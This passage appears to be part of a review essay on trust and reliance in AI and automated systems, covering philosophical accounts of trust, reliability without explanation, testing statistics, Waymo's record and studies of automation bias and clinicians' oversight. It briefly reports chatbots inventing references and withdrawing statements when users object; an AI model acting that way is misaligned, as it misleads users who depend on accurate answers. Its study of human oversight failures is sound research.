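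Trust of this kind can survive some doubts. A scientist who studies how memory fails still trusts her own memory if she acts on what she remembers about breakfast or a doctor's appointment. Trust can also disappear while reliance continues. After another driver swerved across a country road and hit him head-on, Nguyen relied on other drivers as much as before and thought no worse of the average driver's goodwill, but he could no longer stop worrying about them. This is probably his best example, because neither reliance nor a belief about other people's motives explains what he lost.

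Nguyen also has an answer to Baier's test, under which only people can betray. He points out that people say their memory or their shaking hands have betrayed them. He argues that this is because trust makes things part of a person's own agency, their capacity to act on purpose, so that they use these things as directly as their own limbs. When a bookshelf collapses, its owner is annoyed, but a driver whose steering fails reacts much more sharply, because the car had become part of how the driver acts.

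A sceptic can reply that "betrayal" is only a metaphor here. Nguyen disagrees and argues that even a metaphor would need explaining, since people use it for some failures and not for others. Viehoff suggests a weaker link between the two cases, which is that both suddenly reverse a settled expectation. That seems easier to defend than the claim that a rope can betray someone. Nguyen does not deny that people also trust one another in the ways Jones and Hawley describe, so his disagreement with Ryan is narrower than it looks. Ryan could accept that the unquestioning attitude exists but refuse to call it trust.

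### A rope, a calendar and a chatbot

A beginner and an expert climber may have equally good evidence that the same rope will hold. Beginners have often read that modern ropes do not break in normal use, but they still cannot stop thinking about the rope. The climbing coach Arno Ilgner has them jump off a little above their last anchor point until they are bored, then repeat this from slightly higher. Eventually they stop thinking about the rope and can concentrate on the climb. Baier's distinction between reliance and trust does not capture this change, because she would say that both the beginner and the expert merely rely on the rope.

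Nguyen and Ferrario's group can both describe a climber's trust in a rope, but they seem to differ about inspections. For Ferrario's group, a climber who examines the rope for damage before every climb is monitoring it, and so trusts it less. Nguyen's account allows the climber to question the rope on the ground and then trust it fully on the wall. This is closer to how careful people treat equipment, and it suggests that unquestioning trust can be compatible with a strict routine of checks.

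A phone calendar is harder to inspect. Nguyen says that he goes where its alerts send him and assumes he is free when there are none. Relying on the absence of alerts is arguably riskier, because he might question a strange appointment but has no cue that one is missing. He and his wife also keep a shared shopping list online, and whoever is at the shop buys what is on it. He therefore trusts his wife, his own past self and the software together. If Google altered the list, he would probably buy the wrong things. Goldberg's view fits this case better than it fits the old rope, since the company keeps control of the product after selling it. But if Nguyen entered the wrong date for a meeting, neither Google nor the phone has failed him.

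Ropes and calendars do not talk, whereas a chatbot answers questions much as a knowledgeable person would, so people may trust it as they would trust a person. Pritchard (2026), in *Generative AI is untrustworthy*, argues that this is a mistake and that trusting a chatbot as an object is also a mistake. (Generative AI is the kind that produces text or images, and includes chatbots.)

Pritchard argues that personal trust requires, at a minimum, that an informant present what they believe to be true. He borrows Jennifer Lackey's example of a creationist schoolteacher who teaches evolution very well because her job requires it. Her pupils can and should rely on what she tells them, but Pritchard thinks a pupil who learned what she believed would feel betrayed. In his view, generative AI cannot meet the condition because it does not understand its own output and so cannot believe it. He compares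 it to a thermometer in this respect, though he acknowledges that some researchers disagree about whether it understands. Failing the condition does little to settle whether people should rely on AI in practice, since the pupils were right to rely on the schoolteacher anyway.

Pritchard argues that it is appropriate to rely on an object only if the outcome is *safe*, meaning that it could not easily fail to occur. A probable outcome is not necessarily safe. Suppose a parachute opens 99% of the time but has a design flaw that makes it nearly fail on every jump. Pritchard calls it reliable but unsafe, so no one should trust it. He thinks generative AI is similar. It usually gives accurate answers, but it is indifferent to truth, so it can easily produce a false one, such as a reference to a source that does not exist. He also thinks knowledge requires safety, so believing a true claim only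 because a chatbot made it does not count as knowing it.

Pritchard's lottery example separates probability from safety better than the parachute does, because a parachute that fails once in a hundred jumps is too dangerous on probability alone. Someone who has worked out the enormous odds against winning still does not *know* that their ticket has lost, whereas someone who reads the result in a respected newspaper does. But it is sensible to rely on the ticket's losing, for instance by not spending the prize in advance. Safety may therefore be necessary for knowledge but not for reasonable reliance.

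It is also doubtful that one verdict fits all generative AI, because whether an answer could easily have been wrong depends on the question and the system. A chatbot that invents an obscure reference may still reliably name the capital of France. Some of Pritchard's evidence is old for this field. To show that AI does not see images as people do, he cites a 2019 study of how pixel changes too slight for a person to see can ruin a system's description of an image. He takes chatbots' readiness to withdraw a false statement when a user objects as a sign that they do not care about truth, but this would be better evidence if they withdrew true statements as readily.

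Pritchard's practical advice holds despite these objections. He accepts that people can gain knowledge by using generative AI if they look out for errors and have independent support for its output. In Nguyen's terms, they should rely on the chatbot but keep questioning it. Pritchard notes that parachutes carry a second canopy in case the first fails, and a user who looks up a chatbot's references has a similar backup.

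### What depends on the word

Philosophers were still arguing about trust and reliance at the end of 2025, and Ferrario sees no end to the dispute. He proposes to start from reliance and treat trust as a matter of degree. On his account, a person trusts a system more when they put less effort into monitoring it or become more confident that it will succeed. Any reliance therefore involves at least a little trust, so no line separates the two.

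Ferrario gives the example of Bob, a lung specialist who uses an AI system to check X-rays for COVID-19. Bob and his colleagues all follow the system when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. But Bob also rereads the documentation, interrupts other doctors for second opinions and has an engineer build him a special interface. He trusts the system less than his colleagues do and does more work to get equally good results. The extra work may help him later if it gives him good grounds to check less. Ferrario adds that Bob's trust could grow even if hospital rules forced him to keep checking, because his confidence could still rise.

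This approach has the advantage that researchers can measure reliance and monitoring. Studies of trust in AI have used many incompatible measures, some of them a single survey question. Ferrario concedes that nobody has yet tested the quantitative model systematically, and that some philosophers will never accept it. The model may define trust no better than its rivals do, but Bob doesn't need a definition to decide when to follow the system, how long to spend checking it and whether its record justifies checking less. Nor does a climber deciding when to retire a rope, or a chatbot user deciding whether to look up a reference. *Intentional machines*, a defence of trust in medical AI, separates the objection that people *cannot* trust AI from the objection that they *should not*. These practical decisions concern only what people should do, and they depend on how well the system performs and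 how much harm a mistake would do.

Responsibility for an automated system's failures does not depend on whether people call the system trustworthy. If a self-driving car crashes because of a fault in its decision-making, Ryan thinks it would be absurd for the manufacturer to escape blame by pointing to the car's autonomy. A follower of Nguyen can agree, and a court can hold the manufacturer liable without a theory of trust. But Ryan worries that calling the car trustworthy may obscure the manufacturer's responsibility by making the car sound like something that could take the blame itself.

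Viehoff thinks either a broad or a narrow concept of trust would work if everyone used it knowingly. The danger comes from mixing the two, when people speak of trusting machines and then expect goodwill and accountability from them, which it only makes sense to expect from people. He cites an experimental study in which younger adults were more likely than older ones to attribute agency and responsibility to technology that seemed autonomous. The confusion may therefore be real, though the study does not show that talk of trust causes it. Viehoff also thinks the sceptics have overlooked a drawback of restricting the word to people. It would rule out distrusting a machine as well, and people would lose an ordinary way of saying that something is wrong with it.

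The choice between "reliance" and "trust" matters most when trust becomes the goal. In *Before and beyond trust*, Kerasidou, Kerasidou and colleagues describe efforts by public bodies and technology companies to remedy a "public trust deficit" in medical AI, and argue that focusing on trust is at best ineffective. A publicity campaign could raise trust without making any system more accurate. If a hospital announces that patients now trust its AI more, readers cannot tell whether patients have stopped questioning the system's results or believe that the hospital will answer for any mistakes.

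## When it is reasonable to rely on what no one can explain

When a hospital's AI system marks a scan as cancerous, even the system's makers may be unable to say why. The hospital can still count how often the system has been right. Several philosophers think a good enough record justifies relying on such a system even if no one can explain how it works. On this view, Hardwig's chain of deference can end with a tester who has checked the system's answers against the facts but does not understand how it produces them.

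### Reliability in place of explanation

Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, turned this idea into a theory called *computational reliabilism*. They were writing about large computer simulations. If scientists had to check every step of a simulation before believing its result, they would never be justified in believing one. Durán and Formanek took their answer from the philosopher Alvin Goldman, who held that a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process, one that tends to produce true beliefs. Goldman used the example of an espresso machine. A good cup today makes a good cup tomorrow more likely if the machine is reliable, but not if an unreliable machine made it by luck.

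Goldman did not require people to know that a process is reliable, but Durán and Formanek think a researcher who relies on a simulation should be able to give reasons for thinking it reliable. Those reasons must come from methods that are themselves reliable. Some come from *verification*, which checks that the program correctly solves the equations it is supposed to solve, and from *validation*, which compares its results with the world. Others come from the past successes and failures of the techniques used in the program, and from expert judgement, which Durán and Formanek consider weak evidence by itself.

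Researchers can also build several models and see which results they share. Marco Ajelli and colleagues did this for an influenza epidemic in Italy. One model simulated individual people and their contacts, while the other divided the population into regions linked by travel. The two agreed closely on when the epidemic would peak, although the share of the population infected was 5 to 10% larger in the regional model. The agreement is some evidence that the timing is right, but it isn't conclusive, because both models used the same initial conditions and could share a mistake.

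*Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) extends the theory to machine learning. Its "reliability indicators" cover a system's technical performance, its fit with established scientific knowledge, and the scrutiny it has withstood from other people, such as attempts to replicate its results. The paper treats a track record as only evidence of reliability. It counts a system as reliable if the system would usually give true results over an appropriate range of cases, including cases that have not come up yet.

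Durán's main example of a system that fails the test is a neural network that two computer scientists, Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang, trained in 2016 to tell criminals from non-criminals by their faces. They used about 1,850 ID photographs, roughly 1,120 of which showed people with no convictions. The network scored 0.954 on a standard measure of accuracy, meaning it could usually pick out the criminal when given one photograph from each group. When Wu and Zhang retrained it with randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, about as good as guessing, so it had apparently found some real difference between the two sets of photographs. Durán argues that its output still doesn't justify any belief about whether someone is a criminal. What counts as a crime depends on laws and social circumstances, and no accepted science connects it with facial features such as the distance between the eyes.

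He is surely right about the network, but his reason fits awkwardly with his theory. If a system is reliable when it is usually right, and this one was, it is not obvious why it also needs scientific backing. Scientific backing probably matters because it is evidence about cases outside the test. Wu and Zhang tried to rule out differences in lighting and clothing, but two sets of photographs can differ in ways that nobody thinks to check. Their test also contained a far higher proportion of criminals than the general population does. Suppose the network were right about 95% of people in each group, and 1 person in 100 had a conviction. Out of 10,000 people, it would correctly flag 95 and wrongly flag 495, so about five in six of those it flagged would have no conviction.

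Durán and Pozzi raise two further difficulties. The first is that a cancer-detection system can be right nearly all the time, and so count as reliable under computational reliabilism, yet still tell a patient with cancer that they are healthy. The same is true of any good doctor, so this hardly refutes the theory. But it does show that "usually right" is too crude a standard, because how many errors people should accept depends on how much harm each one does. The second difficulty is that testers rarely have every relevant indicator and may give too much weight to the few they have.

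### Drugs and doctors

Doctors relied on treatments they could not explain long before AI. The philosopher Alex John London compares opaque AI systems with drugs such as aspirin, which doctors prescribed for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain. It is still uncertain why lithium stabilises mood. Doctors use these drugs because patients who take them get better. Grote, in *The Allure of Simplicity*, describes this reasoning as a consistency argument. It holds that AI models should meet the same standards of evidence as other medical interventions, so good trials should be enough for a program if they are enough for a drug that nobody can explain.

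London adds that a convincing explanation can do harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing more tissue would make breast cancer less likely to return, and it took clinical trials to show they were wrong. Some researchers expected high doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to prevent lung cancer, but they stopped one trial early because the disease was more common among people taking the supplements.

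A well-known case seems to count against him. In *Intelligible Models for Healthcare* (2015), Rich Caruana and colleagues described a neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia more accurately than other models. It rated patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. This was true in the hospital data, but only because doctors sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care. Using the network to decide who could safely go home would have endangered them, so Caruana's team preferred a less accurate model that they could read and correct.

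London replies that the network had correctly predicted who would die under existing treatment, and that the mistake would be to use its prediction to answer a different question. He proposes that regulators test AI systems against existing care and approve them for specific tasks, much as they approve drugs for specific conditions. This is sensible, but someone has to notice that the two questions differ. Caruana's team noticed because a simpler model, trained on the same data, had produced a rule about asthma that people could read.

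The comparison with drugs is also weaker for systems that change. Every aspirin tablet contains the same active molecule and human bodies change slowly, so a trial from decades ago still applies. The maker of an AI system may replace it next month, and tests of the old version may not apply to the new one.

A related argument is that human experts are opaque too. A doctor who judges how a patient's age or other illnesses will affect a treatment draws on associations that nobody can inspect, and London points out that the doctor's explanation afterwards may be a rationalisation. *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (2026) also describes humans as "fundamentally opaque", and argues that people could reasonably consider an opaque military system capable and reliable if it kept working as intended under a wide variety of test conditions. This argument may be harder to apply in war, since an enemy will look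 for conditions that the testers did not try.

Philosophers of science have had a similar dispute about research that uses AI. Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, starts from the widely accepted view that scientists must trust colleagues whose work they cannot check, and that only agents who can answer for their actions can be trusted in this way. She thinks opaque AI creates a problem here because no one can take proper responsibility for how it works. Peters (2024), in *Living with Uncertainty*, agrees that science needs trust, but replies that people can take responsibility for opaque systems and that Koskinen overlooks similarities between human and AI opacity.

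The comparison with humans shows that anyone who demands complete transparency would have to reject human experts as well, but it doesn't show that the same amount of testing is enough for both. An examiner can learn a lot about a medical student from fifty questions, because earlier students who passed similar exams became competent doctors and people tend to make familiar kinds of mistakes. An AI system might answer the same fifty questions correctly and then fail at something no doctor would get wrong. Its mistakes can also reach more patients than one doctor's, because a fault in a popular model can affect every hospital that uses it on the same day.

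### Whether reliance needs an explanation

Three philosophers debated in 2025 whether people can appropriately trust an AI system that no one can explain. Baron (2025), in *Trust, Explainability and AI*, accepts that some kinds of trust may require an explanation, but thinks those kinds are not appropriate for AI. In a radio interview, ABC's *AI, reliability and trust* (2025), he gives the example of trusting a friend to feed a cat out of goodwill, which involves understanding why the friend acts. Like Ryan, he doubts that current AI systems have any goodwill. He thinks good evidence that a system works is enough for the kinds of trust that do suit AI, such as relying on the system without constantly questioning it.

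Baron applies this even to a device that nobody could explain in principle. Suppose someone finds an alien object that is very good at suggesting recipes they like. He thinks they can reasonably rely on it once they have used it for long enough. Knowing that somebody understands a device makes it easier to rely on, but he does not think this knowledge is strictly necessary. A hospital could likewise measure how accurate a diagnostic system is, and whether it is equally accurate in America and Australia, without examining how it works.

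Ning Fan took the opposite view in a reply, *Explainability Is Necessary for AI's Trustworthiness* (2025). According to Robertson's *AI, Trust and Reliability* (2025), Fan holds that these systems are not fit to be trusted because they are opaque, while Baron holds that people can trust them if there is a sound basis for predicting what the systems will do. Robertson argues that Baron's case is stronger than Fan allows.

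Baron seems right that reliance does not always need an explanation, but his alien device is an easy case because a bad recipe spoils only one dinner and the cook notices on tasting it. If the device prescribed medicines, its owner might discover a mistake too late or never. Someone who sided with Fan could add that past success supports predictions only about similar cases, and that people often need to understand a mechanism to know which cases are similar. An engineer knows that rust will weaken a bridge but repainting it won't. The owner of the alien device can't tell whether it would still work for a guest with a nut allergy, except by trying it. So people can rely on a device without an explanation, but they need to have tested it under more conditions than if they understood it.

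Explanations need a track record of accuracy too. Durán and Pozzi point out that if a second program explains an opaque system, that program could also be wrong. A third program could explain the second, but at some point someone has to either rely on a program because it has proved accurate or inspect it directly.

Baron was less comfortable about the longer term. He told his interviewer that people might do better to give up some efficiency and use complex systems only if they understand them well. He saw this as partly a political question about what relationship people want with governments and institutions.

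### How many trials are enough

A prediction from past performance needs enough trials, conditions that stay alike, failures that people notice and testers who are free to report them. How many trials are enough depends on how rare the failures have to be. Suppose a system has the same chance *p* of failing on every trial, and that the trials are independent. The chance of getting through *n* trials without a failure is then (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this chance at 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect record:

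(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Dividing 3 by 300 shows that a system that has never failed in 300 trials could still fail about once in every 100. Statisticians call this rate a 95% upper bound, because if the true rate were any higher, 300 trials without a failure would happen less than 5% of the time.

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock applied this reasoning to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). The death rate on American roads was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its cars were no more deadly than that, a company would have to drive them about 275 million miles without a single death. A hundred cars running day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

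The test is also hard for safe cars to pass. Even if driverless cars caused deaths at a fifth of the rate of human drivers, they would have a 45% chance of at least one death in 275 million miles. One death would raise the distance needed to about 435 million miles.

Aviation regulators want much lower failure rates, usually about one in a billion flight hours for a fault that would destroy an airliner. To show this by testing alone, a manufacturer would need 3 billion hours without such a fault, which is more than 340,000 years of continuous flight for one aircraft. Engineers instead combine the test records of individual parts with their knowledge of how the parts depend on one another, and they add backups so that no single failure is fatal. The first passengers on a new type of airliner therefore rely partly on the engineers' understanding of how it works, while later passengers can also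 rely on its record on earlier flights.

A popular AI model can collect millions of trials in a day, so getting enough of them may be less of a problem, but it is harder for a single institution. A hospital that reads 100 scans a day with an AI system, and gets a new version every three months, will have about 9,000 results from each version. Even if it finds no mistakes in them, the true error rate could be as high as 1 in 3,000.

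### Changes, hidden failures and silence

The formula assumes a constant chance of failure, which is roughly true of airliners. Aircraft of one type share a design that regulators have approved, and the manufacturer needs approval to change it significantly. But an old safety record can mislead people when a change goes wrong. The Boeing 737 had flown for about fifty years when Boeing added new flight-control software to the 737 MAX. The software contributed to two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, that killed 346 people.

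AI developers change their systems much more often. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, note that developers may retrain a model within months or weeks and replace it before anyone has finished reviewing the old one. The new version is often better, and a developer whose last ten updates all went well has some reason to trust the eleventh. But that record covers only ten updates, and users can't simply count the millions of answers from earlier versions as evidence that the new one is reliable.

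A system can also stay the same while the conditions around it change. Durán describes how IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, had some success in the United States, though reports suggest this success was exaggerated. In South Korea and Denmark, only a fraction of its recommendations matched or came close to local doctors' judgement. The local doctors were not necessarily right, but a good record in American hospitals was not enough to show that the system would be reliable elsewhere. Volkswagen's cars behaved differently in the official test than on the road, so repeating the test a thousand times would not have exposed the cheating.

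People also have to notice the failures. An airliner crash is hard to miss, and the aircraft carries recorders to help investigators find the cause. But when an AI model leaves an important point out of a summary, the reader may never know. If people notice and report only one failure in ten, the upper bound on the failure rate becomes ten times higher, so 300 trials with no reported failures would be compatible with a failure rate of 10%.

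The Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine of the 1980s, shows how a hidden fault can make a safety record misleading. Its software gave several patients massive overdoses. Durán lists poor testing, cryptic error messages and the lack of a backup safety mechanism among the causes. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner found in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993) that an older machine, the Therac-20, had a related software fault. Separate hardware on the Therac-20 prevented overdoses, so nobody had noticed the fault. The older machine's good record was evidence about its software and hardware together, and the Therac-25 lacked much of that hardware.

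Finally, the people who find failures must be free to report them. In many countries, air accident investigators work independently of the airlines and manufacturers and publish what they find. American pilots can also report their own mistakes confidentially to NASA. AI companies do much of the testing of their own models, choose which results to publish and control how much access outside testers get. If outsiders hear of no failures, they cannot tell whether there were none or whether the company did not disclose them.

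### Waymo's record

Driverless cars now have a record long enough to compare with Kalra and Paddock's calculation. Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (November 2026) on an analysis by Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities. The company analyzed more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 and found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have been.

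The distance happens to be almost exactly the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock asked for, but their figure is for miles without a death, whereas Waymo's analysis compares injury crashes. Injury crashes are much more common than deaths, so the same number of miles gives a far more precise estimate of their rate. An 82% reduction is strong evidence that the cars injure fewer people. It is weaker evidence about deaths, which might not fall by the same proportion because fatal crashes often involve higher speeds and different causes.

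The analysis has other limits. Waymo analyzed its own cars, and the result depends on which human drivers count as comparable. The company has also changed its software over time, so the total combines several versions. The result doesn't cover driver-assistance systems, which rely on a person in the car to take over.

Waymo's safety record is a much better guide to how its cars drive in cities than to how they handle new conditions, such as roadworks on a freeway. In November 2026, according to the same Fortune article, California barred the cars from freeways after several entered a stretch closed for construction and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo, which says that nobody was hurt and nothing collided, then paused its driverless freeway rides nationwide. None of this would have appeared in a count of injury crashes. By the end of the month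 the company had also issued two safety recalls, one of which had no fix yet, according to Carscoops in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (November 2026). A passenger crossing a city by Waymo still has good grounds for relying on the car, probably better than for relying on an unknown human driver.

### Checking the answer instead of the system

People do not need a system's record if they can check each of its answers. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, November 2026) describes an extreme case. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found it with Claude, the company's AI model. The proof is 17 million lines long, and someone who read one line a second without stopping would need more than six months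 to finish it.

Nobody has to read Claude's proof of the Riemann Hypothesis to check it, because it is written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The checker accepts a step only if it follows, by fixed rules, from the axioms and what the proof has already established. The Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain the language and its mathematical library, certified the proof as correct the next day, after several independent checks, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). The proof's correctness doesn't depend on how Claude found it or how many of its other attempts failed. A model whose proofs were wrong 99 times in 100 would still be useful to mathematicians if a checker rejected the wrong ones.

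Mathematicians still rely on the core of the checker, a comparatively small program that people can examine and rewrite independently, and on the computers that run it. They must also make sure that the statement in Lean is the Riemann hypothesis. If someone had defined a term wrongly, the checker would have approved a correct proof of something else. People can read the statement and its definitions themselves, because these are tiny compared with the proof. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026), the mathematician Michael Rubinstein reported checks that confirmed both the original proof and a version of only 76,000 lines. The checks establish that the hypothesis is true, but mathematicians who want to know why will have to study the argument.

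In Durán and Formanek's terms, this is verification without validation. A bank could use similar methods to prove that its software calculates credit scores exactly as its formula prescribes, but not that an applicant will repay a loan, because repayment depends on the applicant's future and does not follow from any definitions. Most everyday decisions are like lending in this respect. A doctor making a diagnosis or a manager choosing whom to hire has no axioms from which to derive the right answer.

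Some of these decisions allow a partial check. Wood and Rebera imagine a security system that flags an unarmed person as a threat. A guard looks at the video, sees that the person has no weapon and does nothing, without needing to know why the system made the mistake. But a check like this usually covers only the people the system flags, so nobody looks again at an armed person it missed. A hospital has the same problem if it orders biopsies when its AI system reports cancer and sends everyone else home.

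A bank learns which of its borrowers fail to repay, but it never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. It therefore can't check how many good customers it turns away, and its record can look excellent even if there are many. Separately, it may owe the people it rejects an explanation.

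## Relying too much and too little

A good record can justify relying on a system, but the person using it still has to decide whether to follow it each time. Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley named two ways of getting this wrong in *Humans and Automation* (1997). *Misuse* is relying on a machine too much, as when a doctor accepts an AI system's wrong diagnosis although a second look at the scan would have exposed the error. *Disuse* is relying on it too little. Their example is people who switch off an alarm because it has given so many false warnings. Researchers now usually call these over-reliance and under-reliance. *Appropriate reliance* means following a system when it is right and not when it is wrong.

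*Trust in Automation* (2004), by John Lee and Katrina See, connects relying too much or too little with trust. It describes *calibration*, the match between how far a person trusts a system and how reliable the system is in the conditions at hand. Suppose a satnav gives good directions 95% of the time overall, but only half the time in a town that has just changed its one-way streets. A driver who trusts it equally everywhere may trust it the right amount on average, but will trust it too much in that town and get lost.

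### Automation bias and complacency

Suppose the driver has used the satnav for years without trouble. She stops reading road signs, and one day she drives past a road-closure notice without seeing it. This is *complacency*, reduced monitoring of a machine that has usually worked. Another driver reads the notice but follows the satnav into the closed road anyway. This is *automation bias*, following a machine's output in place of one's own checking, even when other evidence contradicts it. Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey argued in 2010 that the two overlap, because in both cases people pay too little attention to the information that would reveal the failure. The difference still matters for prevention, because a bigger sign might help the first driver but is less likely to help the second, who had already read the notice.

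Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh produced complacency in a laboratory experiment in 1993. Participants steered a simulated aircraft and managed its fuel while an automated system monitored the engine gauges. They noticed only about a third of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant, but about four-fifths when its reliability kept changing. People whose only job was to watch the gauges did not become complacent, which suggests that the others had shifted their attention to tasks where it seemed more useful.

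This can be a sensible use of effort. Let *p* be the chance that the machine is wrong, *d* the chance that a check would reveal the error, *H* the harm the check would then prevent, and *c* the cost of checking. On average, a check is worth making if

*p* × *d* × *H* > *c*

Suppose a check takes one minute and always works, and a missed error wastes two hours. If the machine is wrong once in 10 times, each check saves 12 minutes on average. If it is wrong once in 1,000 times, each check saves about 7 seconds but takes a minute, so a person who stops checking saves time overall. People seem to weigh effort roughly this way. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of experiments on AI advice, notes that people over-rely less when a right answer is worth more to them. For instance, they might check an email to their boss but not an AI system's reading of the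 mood of a tweet.

The harm from a rare failure may be far greater than two hours' work, and it may fall on someone else. A supervisor who skips a check saves their own time, while the patient or passenger bears the risk. The chance of failure can also rise without warning, and someone who has stopped checking has lost the best way to find out. But a missed failure does not prove that a person was complacent. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki pointed out in *Attention and Complacency* (2000) that even someone who looks at a gauge exactly as often as they should will sometimes be looking elsewhere when something goes wrong.

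### Measuring reliance case by case

To test whether people rely on AI appropriately, researchers often have them judge a case alone, then show them the AI's advice and let them change their answer. Max Schemmer and colleagues proposed two measures for such experiments in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (2023). *Relative AI reliance* is how often people switch to the AI's advice when they were wrong at first and the AI was right. *Relative self-reliance* is how often they keep their own answer when they were right at first and the AI was wrong.

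Suppose a doctor judges 100 scans as showing cancer or not:

| Doctor's first judgement | AI's advice | Scans | What the doctor does | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 40 | Switches on 30 | 30 |
| Right | Wrong | 20 | Resists on 8 | 8 |
| Right | Right | 35 | Keeps her answer | 35 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 5 | Keeps her answer | 0 |

Her relative AI reliance is 30/40 = 0.75, and her relative self-reliance is 8/20 = 0.40. Neither number means much alone, because a doctor who always followed the AI would score 1 on the first and 0 on the second. When she and the AI disagree, she switches to its answer 75% of the time if it is right and 60% of the time if it is wrong, so she is only slightly more likely to accept good advice than bad. With the AI's help she is right on 73 scans, up from 55 on her own, but the AI alone would have been right on 75.

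Many studies report a simpler measure, the share of final decisions that agree with the AI. For this doctor it is 82%, because she already agreed with the AI on 40 scans and gives way on 42 of the other 60. Another doctor could have the same agreement rate and be right on 93 scans, by accepting all of the good advice and only 2 pieces of the bad. A third could have the same rate and be right on only 57, by accepting all of the bad advice and 22 pieces of the good.

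Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (2026), in *Under what influence*, found the same problem in practice. They analysed four studies in which 330 clinicians made more than 15,000 decisions with AI support, using MRI scans, X-rays, heart traces and endoscopy. Clinicians and AI agreed in up to 81% of cases, but how much the AI improved the decisions varied a great deal, which a hospital that looked only at agreement would have missed. The AI influenced the X-ray decisions most. With the MRI scans, clinicians tended to stay with their first answer, which limited how much the AI could help.

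In *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, Benk and Sokol (2026) object that researchers use agreement counts to measure both calibrated trust and appropriate reliance, which are different things. They also argue that calibration makes sense only if there is a known right answer. In their example, a hiker reaches a fork in the trail as a storm approaches, and an AI system correctly says that the left path is shorter. The hiker takes it, finds no shelter, slips and is hurt. Researchers studying reliance would count this as a success because the hiker followed correct advice, but it may have been wiser to wait or turn back.

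Their objection also applies to Schemmer's measures, which need an answer key too. It is strongest for open-ended decisions, such as whether to change careers, and weaker for questions like whether a heart sound is abnormal. Even when there is a right answer, the measures rely on hindsight. If an AI system is right 95% of the time and a doctor cannot tell which 5% of its answers are wrong, always following it may be the best she can do, yet her relative self-reliance will be zero. A low self-reliance score shows that a person accepted wrong advice, but not that they were careless. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) argue that the usual definition of appropriate reliance lacks a statistical basis and can lead to contradictions. They separate how often a person follows the AI from how well the person can tell good advice from bad.

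### A heart-sound system that got worse

Most experiments on AI advice use members of the public, as did 20 of the 22 that Raees and Papangelis reviewed. A trial published in November 2026 is more informative about professional supervisors. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, recruited 30 physicians and 18 final-year medical students. Each listened to 40 recordings of heart sounds and classified them as normal or abnormal with the help of an AI system. The researchers told them that the system had been 96% accurate in tests, but had edited its recommendations so that it was right on nine of the first ten recordings, six of the second ten, five of the third ten and none of the last ten. The last ten sounds also came with pictures of different recordings, as a further clue that something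 was wrong.

The physicians' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Half of them gave their own judgement before seeing each recommendation, and these unaided judgements did not get worse, so tiredness or harder recordings probably do not explain the fall. From the second block onwards, the physicians did better than the failing AI but worse than they would have done without it. Afterwards, only 6 of the 48 mentioned that the system had deteriorated, rising to 18 when the researchers asked directly about changes.

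The decline was harder to notice than it sounds. A physician who does not learn the right answers can only compare the AI's recommendations with their own judgements, which are also fallible. Suppose a physician is right three-quarters of the time and makes mistakes independently of the AI. The two would agree on about seven recordings in the first block, five or six in the second and five in the third, which is too small a change for anyone to be confident of a trend. They would agree on only two or three in the last block, and that drop ought to have been noticeable.

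By then, however, many physicians had begun to doubt themselves. In the group that judged first, confidence in the unaided judgements had fallen significantly by the third block, while trust in the AI did not fall significantly until the fourth. This was reasonable for physicians who believed the 96% accuracy figure the researchers had given them, which was no longer true. If one listener is right 75% of the time and another 96%, a disagreement between them is about eight times as likely to be the first listener's mistake.

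Schlicker and colleagues had expected judging first to help. It is a form of *cognitive forcing*, which makes people think about a case before they can rely on the machine, and Zana Buçinca and colleagues had reported in *To Trust or to Think* (2021) that it reduced over-reliance. In this trial it did not improve performance overall. In the last block, the physicians who judged first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the recommendation first. With only 24 people in each group and widely varying scores, that gap could be due to chance, so the trial is weak evidence that judging first does harm. But it does not support the idea that physicians who have formed an opinion will stick to it when the machine is wrong.

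The trial has other limits. Real systems rarely go from 90% to zero in half an hour of work, and physicians usually know more about a patient than they could learn from one recording. They are also usually busier, which may make failures harder to spot.

### Wrong answers from a chatbot

Users of chatbots also accept many wrong answers, at least on questions designed to mislead them. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments with puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

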